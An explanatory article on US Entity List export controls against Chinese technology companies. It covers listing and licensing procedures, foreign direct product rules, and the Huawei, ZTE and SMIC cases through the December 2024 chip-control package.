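# US Entity List policy toward Chinese technology companies, from Trump's first term to the 2025 truce and after

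## How the Entity List restricts a foreign company

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's public list of foreign companies, universities, government bodies and individuals subject to special export restrictions. Exporters need a license to send US-controlled goods, software or technology to anyone on it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of ordinary commercial items and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). Since the telecommunications company Huawei was added in 2019, the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations have used the list against hundreds of Chinese organizations. In late 2025, an extension of the list's reach became a bargaining chip in the trade truce between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

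BIS first published the list in February 1997. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), the list was originally meant to warn exporters about organizations that might divert their goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing are now far wider.

### Getting on the list and getting off it

Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the government can list an entity if "specific and articulable facts" give it reasonable cause to believe that the entity has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. That is a fairly low bar, since the facts need only support a reasonable belief, and the belief can be about a risk. A company can meet the test without having broken any export rule, even if its conduct involved no American goods.

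The regulation's examples of conduct that can lead to listing include supporting terrorism, making conventional weapons in a way that harms US interests, and obstructing end-use checks, in which US officials verify where exported goods ended up. Under the regulation, foreign policy interests include protecting human rights. A company can also qualify for listing without doing anything itself, for instance if its government keeps preventing end-use checks. The only firm exclusion is that BIS cannot list a US person.

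The interagency End-User Review Committee applies this test. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the committee's membership and procedure. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose a change to the list, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. It can add an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or modify one.

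The committee can therefore list a company over one department's objection, but it needs unanimous agreement to remove a company or to loosen or tighten the terms of its entry. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. Neither of those two boards has to decide unanimously, so a removal that one department blocks in the committee can still be approved if another department appeals.

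Listed companies can ask the committee for removal, in writing and with supporting evidence. If the committee refuses, they cannot appeal within BIS. In November 2025, the committee removed Arrow China Electronics Trading, a components distributor, at the company's request, after receiving information about its relationship to several other listed names and commitments to better export compliance. BIS recorded this in the same Federal Register issue as its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

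A vote to add or remove a company takes effect for exporters only when Commerce publishes the change in the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules. BIS tells exporters that the restrictions on a company being removed continue until that notice appears. The law lets BIS add companies without advance notice or public comment.

### One sale, step by step

A supplier that wants to sell computer servers to a listed company in Shanghai must first determine whether the servers are "subject to the EAR", meaning that the United States claims export jurisdiction over them. If they are not, the Entity List does not stop the sale. BIS's *Part 734* covers everything located in the United States, including goods in transit between two other countries, and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers a server built abroad if the server contains enough controlled American content.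 For China the usual threshold is 25 percent of the server's value, though for some items, including certain chipmaking equipment, any amount can be enough. Published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the rules.

Most everyday goods that are subject to the EAR can go to most buyers without a license. A supplier needs one, however, when a listed company has any of four roles in the deal, each defined by BIS: purchaser, intermediate consignee (an agent, such as a freight forwarder or sometimes a bank, that takes possession of the goods along the way), ultimate consignee (the party that receives them), or end user. If the buyer in Shanghai were unlisted but the freight forwarder were on the list, the supplier would still need a license.

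The supplier then reads the company's entry, because the terms differ from one company to the next. The entry for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, is typical. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) requires a license for all items subject to the EAR and sets the license review policy as "presumption of denial". Some other entries cover only some of these items. License exceptions, which let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a license, are almost never available for sales to listed parties.

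The license review policy is the published standard officials use to judge an application. The most common is a presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse a license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. "Policy of denial" is stricter wording, which BIS used in March 2025 for six subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Case-by-case review is more lenient and presumes neither approval nor denial. Sichuan University has that policy for all items, and the approved licenses included components for treatments of tumors and infectious diseases at the university's hospital, according to BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, a 2024 account of its licensing for China. An entry can also set different policies for different items.

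If the supplier applies, the application goes to BIS and, in cases like this one, to the Defense, State and Energy Departments. BIS's *Part 750* gives BIS nine days to check the application and refer it. The other departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial with reasons, and the rules treat a department that stays silent as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, a separate body, decides. A dissenting department can appeal to the same two higher boards that hear disputes over listings, and then to the President.

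The whole licensing process should take no more than 90 days. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these rules, says Commerce should generally aim for 30. Neither figure reliably predicts the wait, because the official count of days pauses for several reasons, including questions to the applicant and checks on the recipient abroad.

The application can end in three ways:

- **Approval.** BIS grants the license, often with conditions. It covers only the items, end use and parties in the application.
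- **Denial.** BIS sends a notice of intent to deny, and the supplier has 20 days to respond. If BIS does not change its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the supplier can then appeal.
- **Return without action.** BIS sends the application back undecided, typically because of a deficiency that it could not resolve. The supplier can apply again, but the clock restarts and in the meantime it has no license.

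An approval is not necessarily the end of the matter. BIS can revoke any license, in whole or in part, without notice.

### A license requirement and not an embargo

BIS says the list "is not an embargo", and licensing data partly support this. From 2018 through 2023, BIS and the other departments processed 3,934 license applications involving listed parties in China. They approved 2,641, about two-thirds. The other 1,293 were denied, revoked or returned without action.

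Measured by value, the approval rate was lower, at less than 40 percent. Approved licenses were worth about $335 billion and unsuccessful applications $545 billion. These figures don't measure actual trade, because the values are exporters' own estimates, BIS licenses generally last four years, and many go partly unused. The approval rate is also a poor predictor of whether a random sale to a random listed company would be approved. Exporters can read the review policy before they apply, and they tend to apply where they expect to succeed. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both large buyers with unusually permissive review policies, account for many of the approvals.

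Much business with a listed company needs no license. The EAR do not govern imports, so an American company can buy from a listed one, although BIS advises checking whether any US-origin goods for sale reached the seller lawfully. Bank transfers are legal if they do not finance an unlawful export. Some other US lists are harsher. Parties on the Commerce Department's Denied Persons List have lost their export privileges, and the Treasury freezes the property of people and companies on its main sanctions list.

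### Goods made outside the United States

A Chinese company that cannot get a chip from California may be able to get a similar one from a factory in Taiwan. If that chip contains little or no American content, the 25 percent threshold does not cover it. The foreign direct product rule exists for this situation. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* can make a foreign-made item subject to the EAR, even if it contains no American parts, when it is made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology or software.

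There are several such rules, each with two conditions. The first covers the product and the technology behind it, and the second covers where the product is going or who will get it. In the Entity List versions, the second condition depends on a footnote in a company's entry. BIS wrote footnote 1 for Huawei, footnote 4 marks companies involved in supercomputing and advanced AI, and footnote 5 concerns chipmaking equipment.

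Two companies on the list can face quite different restrictions, even under the same review policy. For a company without a footnote, the license requirement covers American goods and foreign goods with enough American content. For a company with footnote 1 or 4, it also covers many other foreign-made goods, and it can apply even when the listed company is not the direct customer. For example, a Taiwanese manufacturer may need a US license to sell chips to an equipment assembler if the manufacturer knows the chips will go into equipment that such a company has ordered.

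### Subsidiaries

For most of the list's history, a listing covered a company's branches and operating divisions, because they are legally the same entity as the company. It did not cover parents, sister companies or separately incorporated subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. Selling to an unlisted subsidiary was still a violation if the subsidiary was acting as a front or an agent for its listed parent, so BIS urged exporters to make sure that the goods would stay with the subsidiary.

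A new company is cheap to set up, and BIS had to find and list each one separately. It listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until two years later. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, BIS conceded that this approach could enable evasion and extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, six weeks after it took effect, and subsidiaries were again restricted only if they were listed themselves.

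### Controls that do not use the list

The Entity List restricts particular buyers, while a country-wide control restricts a type of item for every buyer in the country, listed or not. The best-known country-wide controls on China are those on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, which BIS introduced in October 2022. A buyer can get around a listing by working through a new company, but a country-wide control would still apply to that company. Sellers can get around a country-wide control by designing a product just below the technical limit, although sales of that product to a listed buyer are still restricted if the buyer's entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

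BIS uses the Entity List alongside country-wide controls, as a backstop that covers less sensitive goods for selected companies. In 2024 it called the country-wide controls more durable and effective. It was answering a congressional request for data on its approvals for listed companies, so it had some interest in playing down the importance of those approvals, but its point about evasion is sound.

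BIS can also act without publishing anything. It can tell a specific company that it needs a license for particular items, customers or destinations, in what exporters call an "is-informed" letter. The Entity List regulation allows such letters where there is an unacceptable risk that someone is fronting for a listed party, or where an unlisted company meets the ordinary test for listing. Several other parts of the EAR give BIS similar powers. Under the Entity List provision, BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

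A letter binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may not know it exists. It can also take effect more abruptly than a listing. When BIS listed the Inspur subsidiaries, it gave goods already in transit about a month to arrive under the old rules. When a letter informs an exporter of a license requirement, the exporter must generally halt any affected shipment already in transit until it has a license.

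On April 9, 2025, the US government restricted the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia sold in China, by notifying the company directly. Nvidia (2025) disclosed to investors that it now needed a license to export the H20, or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. The requirement also covered a group of other restricted countries and companies headquartered in any of them. Officials said they were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The restriction applied to the chip regardless of the buyer, and the government added no one to the Entity List because of it. The committee's unanimity rule, which protects entries on the list, therefore did not protect the H20 restriction from being lifted.

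## Trump's first term: Huawei and SMIC are listed while licensed trade continues

A year before listing Huawei, the first Trump administration imposed a harsher penalty on another Chinese telecommunications company, ZTE, and lifted it about three months later. The penalty was a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. In March 2017, ZTE had agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and obstructing the investigation. It had also accepted a seven-year denial order that BIS would suspend as long as ZTE kept to the agreement. BIS activated the order in April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and had paid them full bonuses. The US Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) described the move as a regulatory action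 unrelated to any trade dispute.

Within a month, Trump had tied the ZTE ban to a trade deal with China. In his *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, he wrote that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business and that he had told the Commerce Department to get it done because "Too many jobs in China lost". In his *Tweets of May 16, 2018*, he denied having given in: "Nothing has happened with ZTE except as it pertains to the larger trade deal." The Los Angeles Times (2018), citing an unnamed source, reported that Xi's top economic adviser, Liu He, had told US negotiators there was no chance of a deal while the ban stood. In exchange for relief, China would ease its measures against American farm goods.

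Under the settlement that followed in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board and senior leadership, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). It also accepted a compliance team chosen by Commerce and a new suspended denial order, both for ten years. Still, Trump had promised relief during trade talks, before his officials settled any of these terms.

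### The Huawei listing and its exceptions

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) mainly cited a federal indictment in New York. The indictment charged Huawei with 13 counts, including supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a license and conspiring to obstruct the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. BIS listed the affiliates, not all of which it accused of wrongdoing, because Huawei might otherwise use them to get around its own listing. In August 2019, BIS added 46 more affiliates, bringing the total to 115 Huawei entities.

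The stated grounds did not mention 5G mobile networks. But the government's national security concern initially focused on Huawei's 5G equipment business, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

All the entries required a license for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Within a week, BIS issued a temporary general license that let suppliers keep existing Huawei networks running, support Huawei phones already in use, and share information about security flaws without applying for individual licenses. BIS aimed to give customers time to find other suppliers.

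BIS extended this permission repeatedly, the last time in May 2020. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) summarizes the 25 public comments it received that spring. All 13 comments from companies and trade associations supported the license. The other 12, from individuals or anonymous writers, were highly critical of Huawei, the license or the department. Some commenters said that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers had Huawei equipment in operation. BIS let the license expire in August 2020 and made only the cybersecurity provision permanent.

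Trump made a broader offer six weeks after the listing. After meeting Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka, he told reporters that American companies could keep selling Huawei equipment "where there is no great national emergency problem with it", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Trump in Press Conference*. He explained that the suppliers were unhappy about losing the business. He said that he and Xi had agreed to leave the larger question of Huawei until the end of the trade talks. He also announced that he would hold off on new tariffs and that China would buy American farm products.

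The offer signaled that officials would approve some license applications, but it left Huawei on the list and the license requirement in place. As with ZTE, the president was discussing an export restriction alongside tariffs and agriculture, although this time the restriction remained.

### Closing the gap for chips made abroad

The 2019 listing covered only goods subject to the EAR, which excluded many of the chips Huawei wanted. CSIS describes two ways around the listing. American chipmakers such as Intel and Qualcomm kept selling Huawei many chips they made outside the United States. More importantly, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, was replacing American chips with its own. It designed them with American software and hired foreign contract manufacturers, known as foundries, to make them on largely American equipment.

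Until May 15, 2020, a year after Huawei was listed, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC could still ship Huawei ordinary phone processors designed by HiSilicon in Shenzhen without a license. The chips were not of US origin and never passed through the United States. TSMC used American machines to make them, but the machines were not components of the chips, so they did not count toward the 25 percent threshold for American content. An older foreign direct product rule covered only more sensitive categories, such as items controlled for national security reasons.

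BIS changed this with a new foreign direct product rule, published in the Federal Register (2020), and marked the Huawei entries with footnote 1 to apply it. TSMC now had to ask three questions:

- Did Huawei or one of its listed affiliates produce or develop the design?
- Is any equipment essential to making the chip a direct product of specified American technology or software?
- Does TSMC know that the chip is going to a listed Huawei company?

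The HiSilicon processor met all three conditions, so TSMC needed a license and faced a presumption of denial. BIS counted even testing equipment as essential, which made the second condition easy to meet. TSMC could ship chips already in production on May 15 without a license until September 14. The design could itself become subject to the EAR if HiSilicon had used specified American design software.

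Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross presented the rule as a response to evasion. In the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, he said Huawei had stepped up efforts to undermine the restrictions by developing its own technology. The complaint is slightly odd, because the foundry orders had been lawful under the department's earlier rule, which did not cover them.

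The May rule still depended on who had designed the chip. If another company designed a similar processor and TSMC made it on the same machines, Huawei could buy it without TSMC needing a license. Commenters warned BIS about routes like this, and on August 17, 2020, BIS dropped the design condition. The August rule applied to chips from a plant with the relevant American equipment, "no matter from whose design".

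The August rule also covered sales further up the supply chain, where Huawei was not the direct customer. At the same time, BIS added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, many of them cloud-computing businesses.

The August rule was more lenient toward foreign-made items that could support only telecommunications below the 5G level, such as 4G equipment. BIS replaced the presumption of denial for these items with case-by-case review. But it refused an industry association's request to exempt older chip technology, because it wanted to review every transaction. Companies therefore had to apply for licenses to supply Huawei with many ordinary foreign-made goods, which greatly affected the later licensing figures.

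### Surveillance companies and SMIC

BIS also used the list against Chinese companies for reasons that had little to do with Huawei. In October 2019 it listed 28 organizations over the treatment of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in northwestern China. Twenty were the regional public security bureau and bodies under it. The other eight were technology companies:

- Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras
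- SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, known for facial recognition
- iFlytek, a speech-recognition company
- Xiamen Meiya Pico, a digital forensics company
- Yixin Science and Technology

BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) said that the organizations were implicated in human rights abuses, including mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. It said the security bodies were engaging in activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies were enabling those activities. The rule was not based on a claim that the companies threatened US national security or had broken export law.

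The surveillance companies faced a presumption of denial for nearly everything subject to the EAR, with case-by-case review for a few categories such as consumer goods that protect against chemical or biological agents. BIS applied its new 2020 foreign direct product rule only to Huawei, so they could still buy many foreign-made chips that Huawei could not.

The US Department of Commerce added SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, to the Entity List on December 18, 2020, about a month before Trump left office. The department's *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020) cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian industry supports military modernization, and evidence that SMIC had dealt with military-linked organizations. An official went further in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020), claiming "hard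 evidence" that SMIC's customers were using its chips to support the Chinese military.

BIS applied a narrower license review policy to SMIC than to Huawei. It would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below, and would review everything else case by case. The nanometer figure is an industry label for a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. SMIC mostly made older kinds of chips, and a Commerce official called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline".

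The words "uniquely required" drew that line poorly because, as CSIS points out, nearly all the equipment that can make 10-nanometer chips can also make less advanced ones. Suppliers made this argument in their license applications, which Commerce frequently approved. The clearest exception was extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns, but the only company that sells complete machines for it is Dutch. Many tools that American firms built in Singapore and Malaysia were not of US origin, and in some cases the firms did not need to apply for a license.

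### What BIS licensed

The public first got a detailed look at these approvals on October 21, 2021, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data at the request of its senior Republican, Michael McCaul. The data covered November 9, 2020, to April 20, 2021. In that period, BIS denied only two Huawei applications and one for SMIC, and returned 65 without action, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC*.

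The table sets these figures beside the longer record in BIS's 2024 account of its China licensing. "Decided" includes applications returned without action.

| Listed parties and period | Applications decided | Approved | Approval rate by count | Value approved | Approval rate by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Nov. 9, 2020–Apr. 20, 2021 | 163 | 113 | 69% | $61 billion | Not given |
| SMIC, same period | 206 | 188 | 91% | Nearly $42 billion | Not given |
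| All listed Chinese parties, 2018–2023 | 3,934 | 2,641 | 67% | $335 billion | 38% of about $880 billion |

The two rates in the last row differ because unsuccessful applications were larger, averaging about $420 million each, compared with about $127 million for approved ones.

A single year, 2021, also dominates the totals. Applications involving listed Chinese parties rose from five in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021. The 2021 applications were worth nearly $560 billion, and BIS approved $222 billion of that, about two-thirds of all the value it approved in six years.

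Republicans in Congress saw the 2021 release as evidence of weakness. Senator Marco Rubio told Reuters, in a report carried by the Deccan Herald, that the approvals were another example of President Joe Biden not taking the Chinese threat seriously. McCaul connected the approvals to China's hypersonic weapons program, which he said US technology had likely supported. Bloomberg News' *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes him calling for "more transparency and stricter enforcement". The licensing totals do not show what each license covered or where the goods ended up, so they cannot confirm his suspicion about the weapons program.

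BIS replied that an "arbitrary snapshot" misrepresented its decisions. It said that approval did not mean the goods had shipped, and that exporters used only around half of their licenses. A former Trump administration official agreed that the period was too short to judge the policy by. According to the Deccan Herald, 80 of the 113 Huawei licenses and 121 of the 188 SMIC licenses were for non-sensitive goods that needed a license only because the buyer was listed. That left 33 Huawei licenses and 67 SMIC licenses for other goods, which critics could still question.

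In its 2024 account, BIS added that the dollar figures, which were four-year estimates, included foreign-made consumer goods it had not regulated until the August 2020 rule. Its examples of approved Huawei items include office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors. The rule also covered supply chains, which inflated the totals further, because a company could need a license for test equipment that would stay in a supplier's factory and never go to Huawei.

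BIS was less careful with the applications it did not approve. It cited their value in 2021, $337 billion, as a sign of its unprecedented control over listed companies' access to technology, but much of that sum may also have been optimistic estimates for ordinary goods.

The Trump and Biden administrations both approved licenses. Reuters had reported $87 billion in approved Huawei licenses under Trump after the listing. The congressional data run from about ten weeks before Biden took office to three months after, and the published totals do not divide the approvals between the two presidents. Biden was in office for all but the first three weeks of 2021, so his administration probably approved most of that year's $222 billion, and it approved all the licenses of 2022 and 2023.

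BIS said that many of these approvals followed the policies set for Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020. That fairly answers the charge that Biden had loosened the rules, but his officials also chose to keep those policies. They could be somewhat stricter without changing the published policy, and they seem to have done so with SMIC. Industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021 the government typically denied nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced facilities.

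## The Biden years: listings by sector and the revocation of Huawei licenses

Counting Hong Kong, the Entity List had 218 Chinese entries in 2018 and 787 at the end of 2023. These figures come from BIS's 2024 account of its China licensing, which in one passage describes the growth as "over 300 percent" (it was about 260 percent). Since the count starts in Trump's second year, only part of the increase happened under Biden.

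The bigger change under Biden was that the list came to support country-wide controls, which from October 2022 were the main restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools. BIS considered these controls more effective because they draw a clear line based on what a technology can do. It still used the list for less sensitive and foreign-made goods, and later to tell exporters which Chinese plants it was worried about.

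### October and December 2022

This shift began with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect on October 7 and added no companies to the list. The rule required a license to send anyone in China chips above a set performance level, computers containing them, or certain chipmaking equipment. A supplier also needed a license for any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, if it knew that a Chinese plant would use the item to make advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the computing, "advanced" meant roughly the 16- or 14-nanometer generation and newer.

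BIS would presume denial of most license applications, but it would review sales case by case for plants in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. It expected the chip controls to bring in 1,600 more applications a year.

BIS argued that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods were meant for military programs. If so, a list of known military customers will always be incomplete, which is a good reason to control the technology itself.

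The October package changed the Entity List by adding footnote 4 to the entries of 28 Chinese organizations that BIS had listed between 2015 and 2021. Suppliers already needed a license to send these organizations anything subject to the EAR, and the footnote made more foreign-made products subject to it through a foreign direct product rule. The rule applies when the supplier knows that one of the organizations is a party to the deal or will use the product in certain ways. BIS said that ordinary controls would not work well because many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made outside the United States.

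The 28 included seven national supercomputing centers, the National University of Defense Technology and the processor designer Phytium. They also included five of the eight technology companies that BIS had listed over Xinjiang in 2019: Dahua, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. Hikvision, another of the eight, did not get the footnote.

BIS made its large additions in December, when its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) named 36 organizations, 35 in China and one in Japan. All 36 faced a presumption of denial, but only 21 received footnote 4. BIS described these 21 as major AI chip developers, makers and sellers that were part of, or close to, government bodies supporting the Chinese military. Ten belonged to the Cambricon group, which designs AI chips.

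The best-known addition was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of the flash memory used for storage. BIS listed it without footnote 4, along with its Japanese subsidiary and a related company. BIS cited a risk that they would divert goods to listed companies, including Huawei and Hikvision, but did not say that they had done so.

The chip startup PXW was also listed because of a diversion risk. Shenzhen's city government backed it and a former Huawei executive ran it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*. The lithography machine maker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was listed for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support military modernization.

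YMTC had been on the Unverified List, a milder Commerce Department list for companies whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm. In *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), BIS said that YMTC's addition to the Entity List had nothing to do with blocked inspections, and that it could remove 25 other parties from the Unverified List after successful checks.

### October 2023

Nvidia soon designed two AI chips for China, the A800 and H800, to fall below the 2022 limits. In October 2023, BIS changed the performance thresholds, and the new ones covered both chips. BIS also required licenses to export advanced chips to many other countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get them through third countries, and added more chipmaking tools to the country-wide controls.

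In this package, BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) added only 13 entries, belonging to two companies, Biren and Moore Threads, all subject to footnote 4 and a presumption of denial. Both companies design graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, and depend on foundries to make them. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department’s Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that a foundry would need a BIS license before sending either company the chips it had ordered. Footnote 4 has no performance threshold, so Biren could not avoid it by designing a slower chip.

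### The end of Huawei's chip licenses

BIS could also restrict Huawei further without amending the list, by changing how it decided license applications. In late January 2023, the Financial Times and Reuters reported that officials had stopped approving new licenses for most sales to Huawei. The reported halt covered 4G goods, although BIS had promised in its August 2020 rule to review applications for some of them case by case. BIS published no new policy, so an exporter reading Huawei's entry on the list would not have learned of the change.

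The halt did not affect existing licenses. A supplier that got a four-year license in late 2020 could keep shipping until late 2024. Reuters reported that Intel held a license, issued at the end of Trump's first term, to sell laptop processors to Huawei. Its rival AMD had applied for a similar license early in Biden's term and had never received an answer.

In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometer process. The phone made American suppliers' licenses harder to defend, although revoking them would probably not have kept it off the market, because its main chip was Chinese. House Republicans, including McCaul, asked Commerce to revoke the licenses for sales to both Huawei and SMIC.

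In April 2024, Huawei announced a laptop with a new Intel processor designed for AI tasks. Intel was selling the chip with the US government's permission. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House select committee on China, called it a mystery that the Commerce Department still allowed such sales.

On May 7, 2024, BIS revoked licenses held by Intel and Qualcomm, effective immediately. Both companies confirmed this in securities filings. Intel said the revocation covered consumer-related products for a customer in China, which it did not name, and that its revenue for the quarter would fall below the midpoint of its forecast. Qualcomm had less to lose because it already expected no chip revenue from Huawei after 2024, as it had told investors a few days earlier.

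By July 2024, BIS had revoked eight Huawei licenses that year, according to the official count. The agency did not name the license holders, and the export control statute limits what it can disclose about licensing.

Critics said the administration had acted late, and the dates support them. BIS can revoke a license without notice, yet about 15 months passed between the reported halt on new licenses and the May 2024 revocations. If new sales to Huawei were against US interests in early 2023, it is hard to see why similar sales under old licenses were acceptable.

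The administration defended calibrated licensing by arguing that "export controls are not export bans". A license requirement lets officials review each proposed sale and block the harmful ones. BIS argued that if Huawei could buy a comparable product elsewhere, blocking the American sale might achieve little and would cost US companies revenue that supports their research. Since 1969, Congress has required the government to consider whether comparable products are available abroad.

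This is a good argument for licensing office furniture and touchscreen sensors, which were among the approved items. It is weaker for Intel's laptop processors, because Intel's main competitor in that market is also American and could not get a license.

### December 2024: 140 additions

BIS issued its largest chip package on December 2, 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office. One part added country-wide controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tools and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on. The other part, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), added 140 entries and modified 14. Of the new entries, 136 were in China, two in South Korea and one each in Japan and Singapore.

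Exporters needed a license to supply Chinese plants that made advanced chips, but they often had to work out for themselves which plants those were. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that public comments had asked the government to identify the plants, as well as the companies developing China's own chipmaking tools. The list now identified some of them, although BIS warned exporters to keep checking unlisted customers too.

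The additions fell into several groups:

- **Toolmakers and their suppliers.** The largest group had 110 entries, including the equipment makers Naura, Piotech and ACM Research's Shanghai company, many of their subsidiaries, and Empyrean, which makes chip-design software. BIS said they helped develop or produce chips for military use.
- **Companies linked to Huawei.** BIS listed ten companies, among them the toolmaker SiCarrier and the chipmakers SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En Qingdao, because they might help Huawei support China's drive to make advanced chips domestically.
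- **Investors.** JAC Capital, Wise Road Capital and Wingtech, the owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, were there for helping the Chinese government acquire foreign chip companies and move their capabilities to China.
- **Other plants and research bodies.** These included the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics, two SMIC-related research companies and the Wuhan chipmaker XMC.

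In 2020, Ross had complained that Huawei was undermining the restrictions by developing its own technology. By 2024, the risk that a company would help Huawei do so was a ground for listing that company. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists the package's two main objectives as slowing China's development of advanced AI and "impairing" its domestic chip industry. The same announcement describes the approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest. That description fits the controls on individual tools better than an effort against a whole domestic industry.

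BIS also tightened SMIC's terms. For SMIC's main entry, it replaced the loosely worded 10-nanometer limit of 2020 with a presumption of denial for everything except items for making older 200-millimeter wafers at plants that use that size. It changed the terms of ten more SMIC entries. All the committee's voting departments had to agree to these changes.

### What footnote 5 reaches

BIS created Footnote 5 because American companies could sometimes sell tools to SMIC without a license if they built them in Southeast Asia. The footnote applied to nine of the new entries and seven existing ones, including SMIC, PXW and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua.

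Suppose an American toolmaker's factory in Malaysia has an order from SMIC for a machine that deposits thin films on wafers. The factory first checks whether the machine is on BIS's list of covered equipment and parts, because footnote 5 applies only if it is. Most of the more advanced tools are not on that list because a separate foreign direct product rule, introduced in the same package, covers them for every buyer in China. Footnote 5 adds less advanced tools for selected buyers, a fairly clear example of the Entity List supplementing a country-wide control.

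Next, the factory looks for a link to US technology. The machine qualifies if it comes directly from specified US technology or software, if it was made in a plant whose major equipment does, or if it contains a component from such a plant. The last condition is very broad because BIS presumes that every chip, wherever it was made, was made with at least one American tool. So even one chip in the machine's control system is a warning sign that the factory must resolve before shipping the machine. Separately, the usual 25 percent threshold falls to zero if the machine contains a US-origin chip.

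The factory must then consider what it knows about the buyer. Footnote 5 applies if the factory knows, or has reason to know, that a footnote 5 company is a party to the deal or that the machine will go into equipment that such a company has made, bought or ordered. In this example the customer is SMIC, a footnote 5 company, so footnote 5 applies.

Finally, the license requirement depends on where the machine ships from and where the supplier's parent company is headquartered. BIS exempted most sales from a group of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments it trusted to control important tools themselves. The table gives the main cases, using BIS's code "3B993" for a narrower set of tools that can support advanced chipmaking but also have ordinary uses.

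| Machine ships from | Parent company based in | Footnote 5 license needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Japan or the Netherlands | Japan or the Netherlands | Nothing |
| South Korea | South Korea | 3B993 tools, if South Korea has no equivalent control |
| Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan | Japan or the Netherlands | 3B993 tools |
| Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan | United States, Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan | All covered equipment |

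The Malaysian factory in the example needs a license, but a Japanese competitor shipping a similar machine from Japan needs one only if Japan's own rules require it.

License review policy varied among footnote 5 companies. BIS presumed it would deny license applications for Si'En Qingdao, but for SwaySure and Pengxinxu it would consider less sensitive items case by case. XMC could receive some equipment without individual licenses, through an exception for plants not yet making advanced chips. Exporters using this exception had to notify BIS 45 days before shipping and report every year that nobody was using the equipment for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

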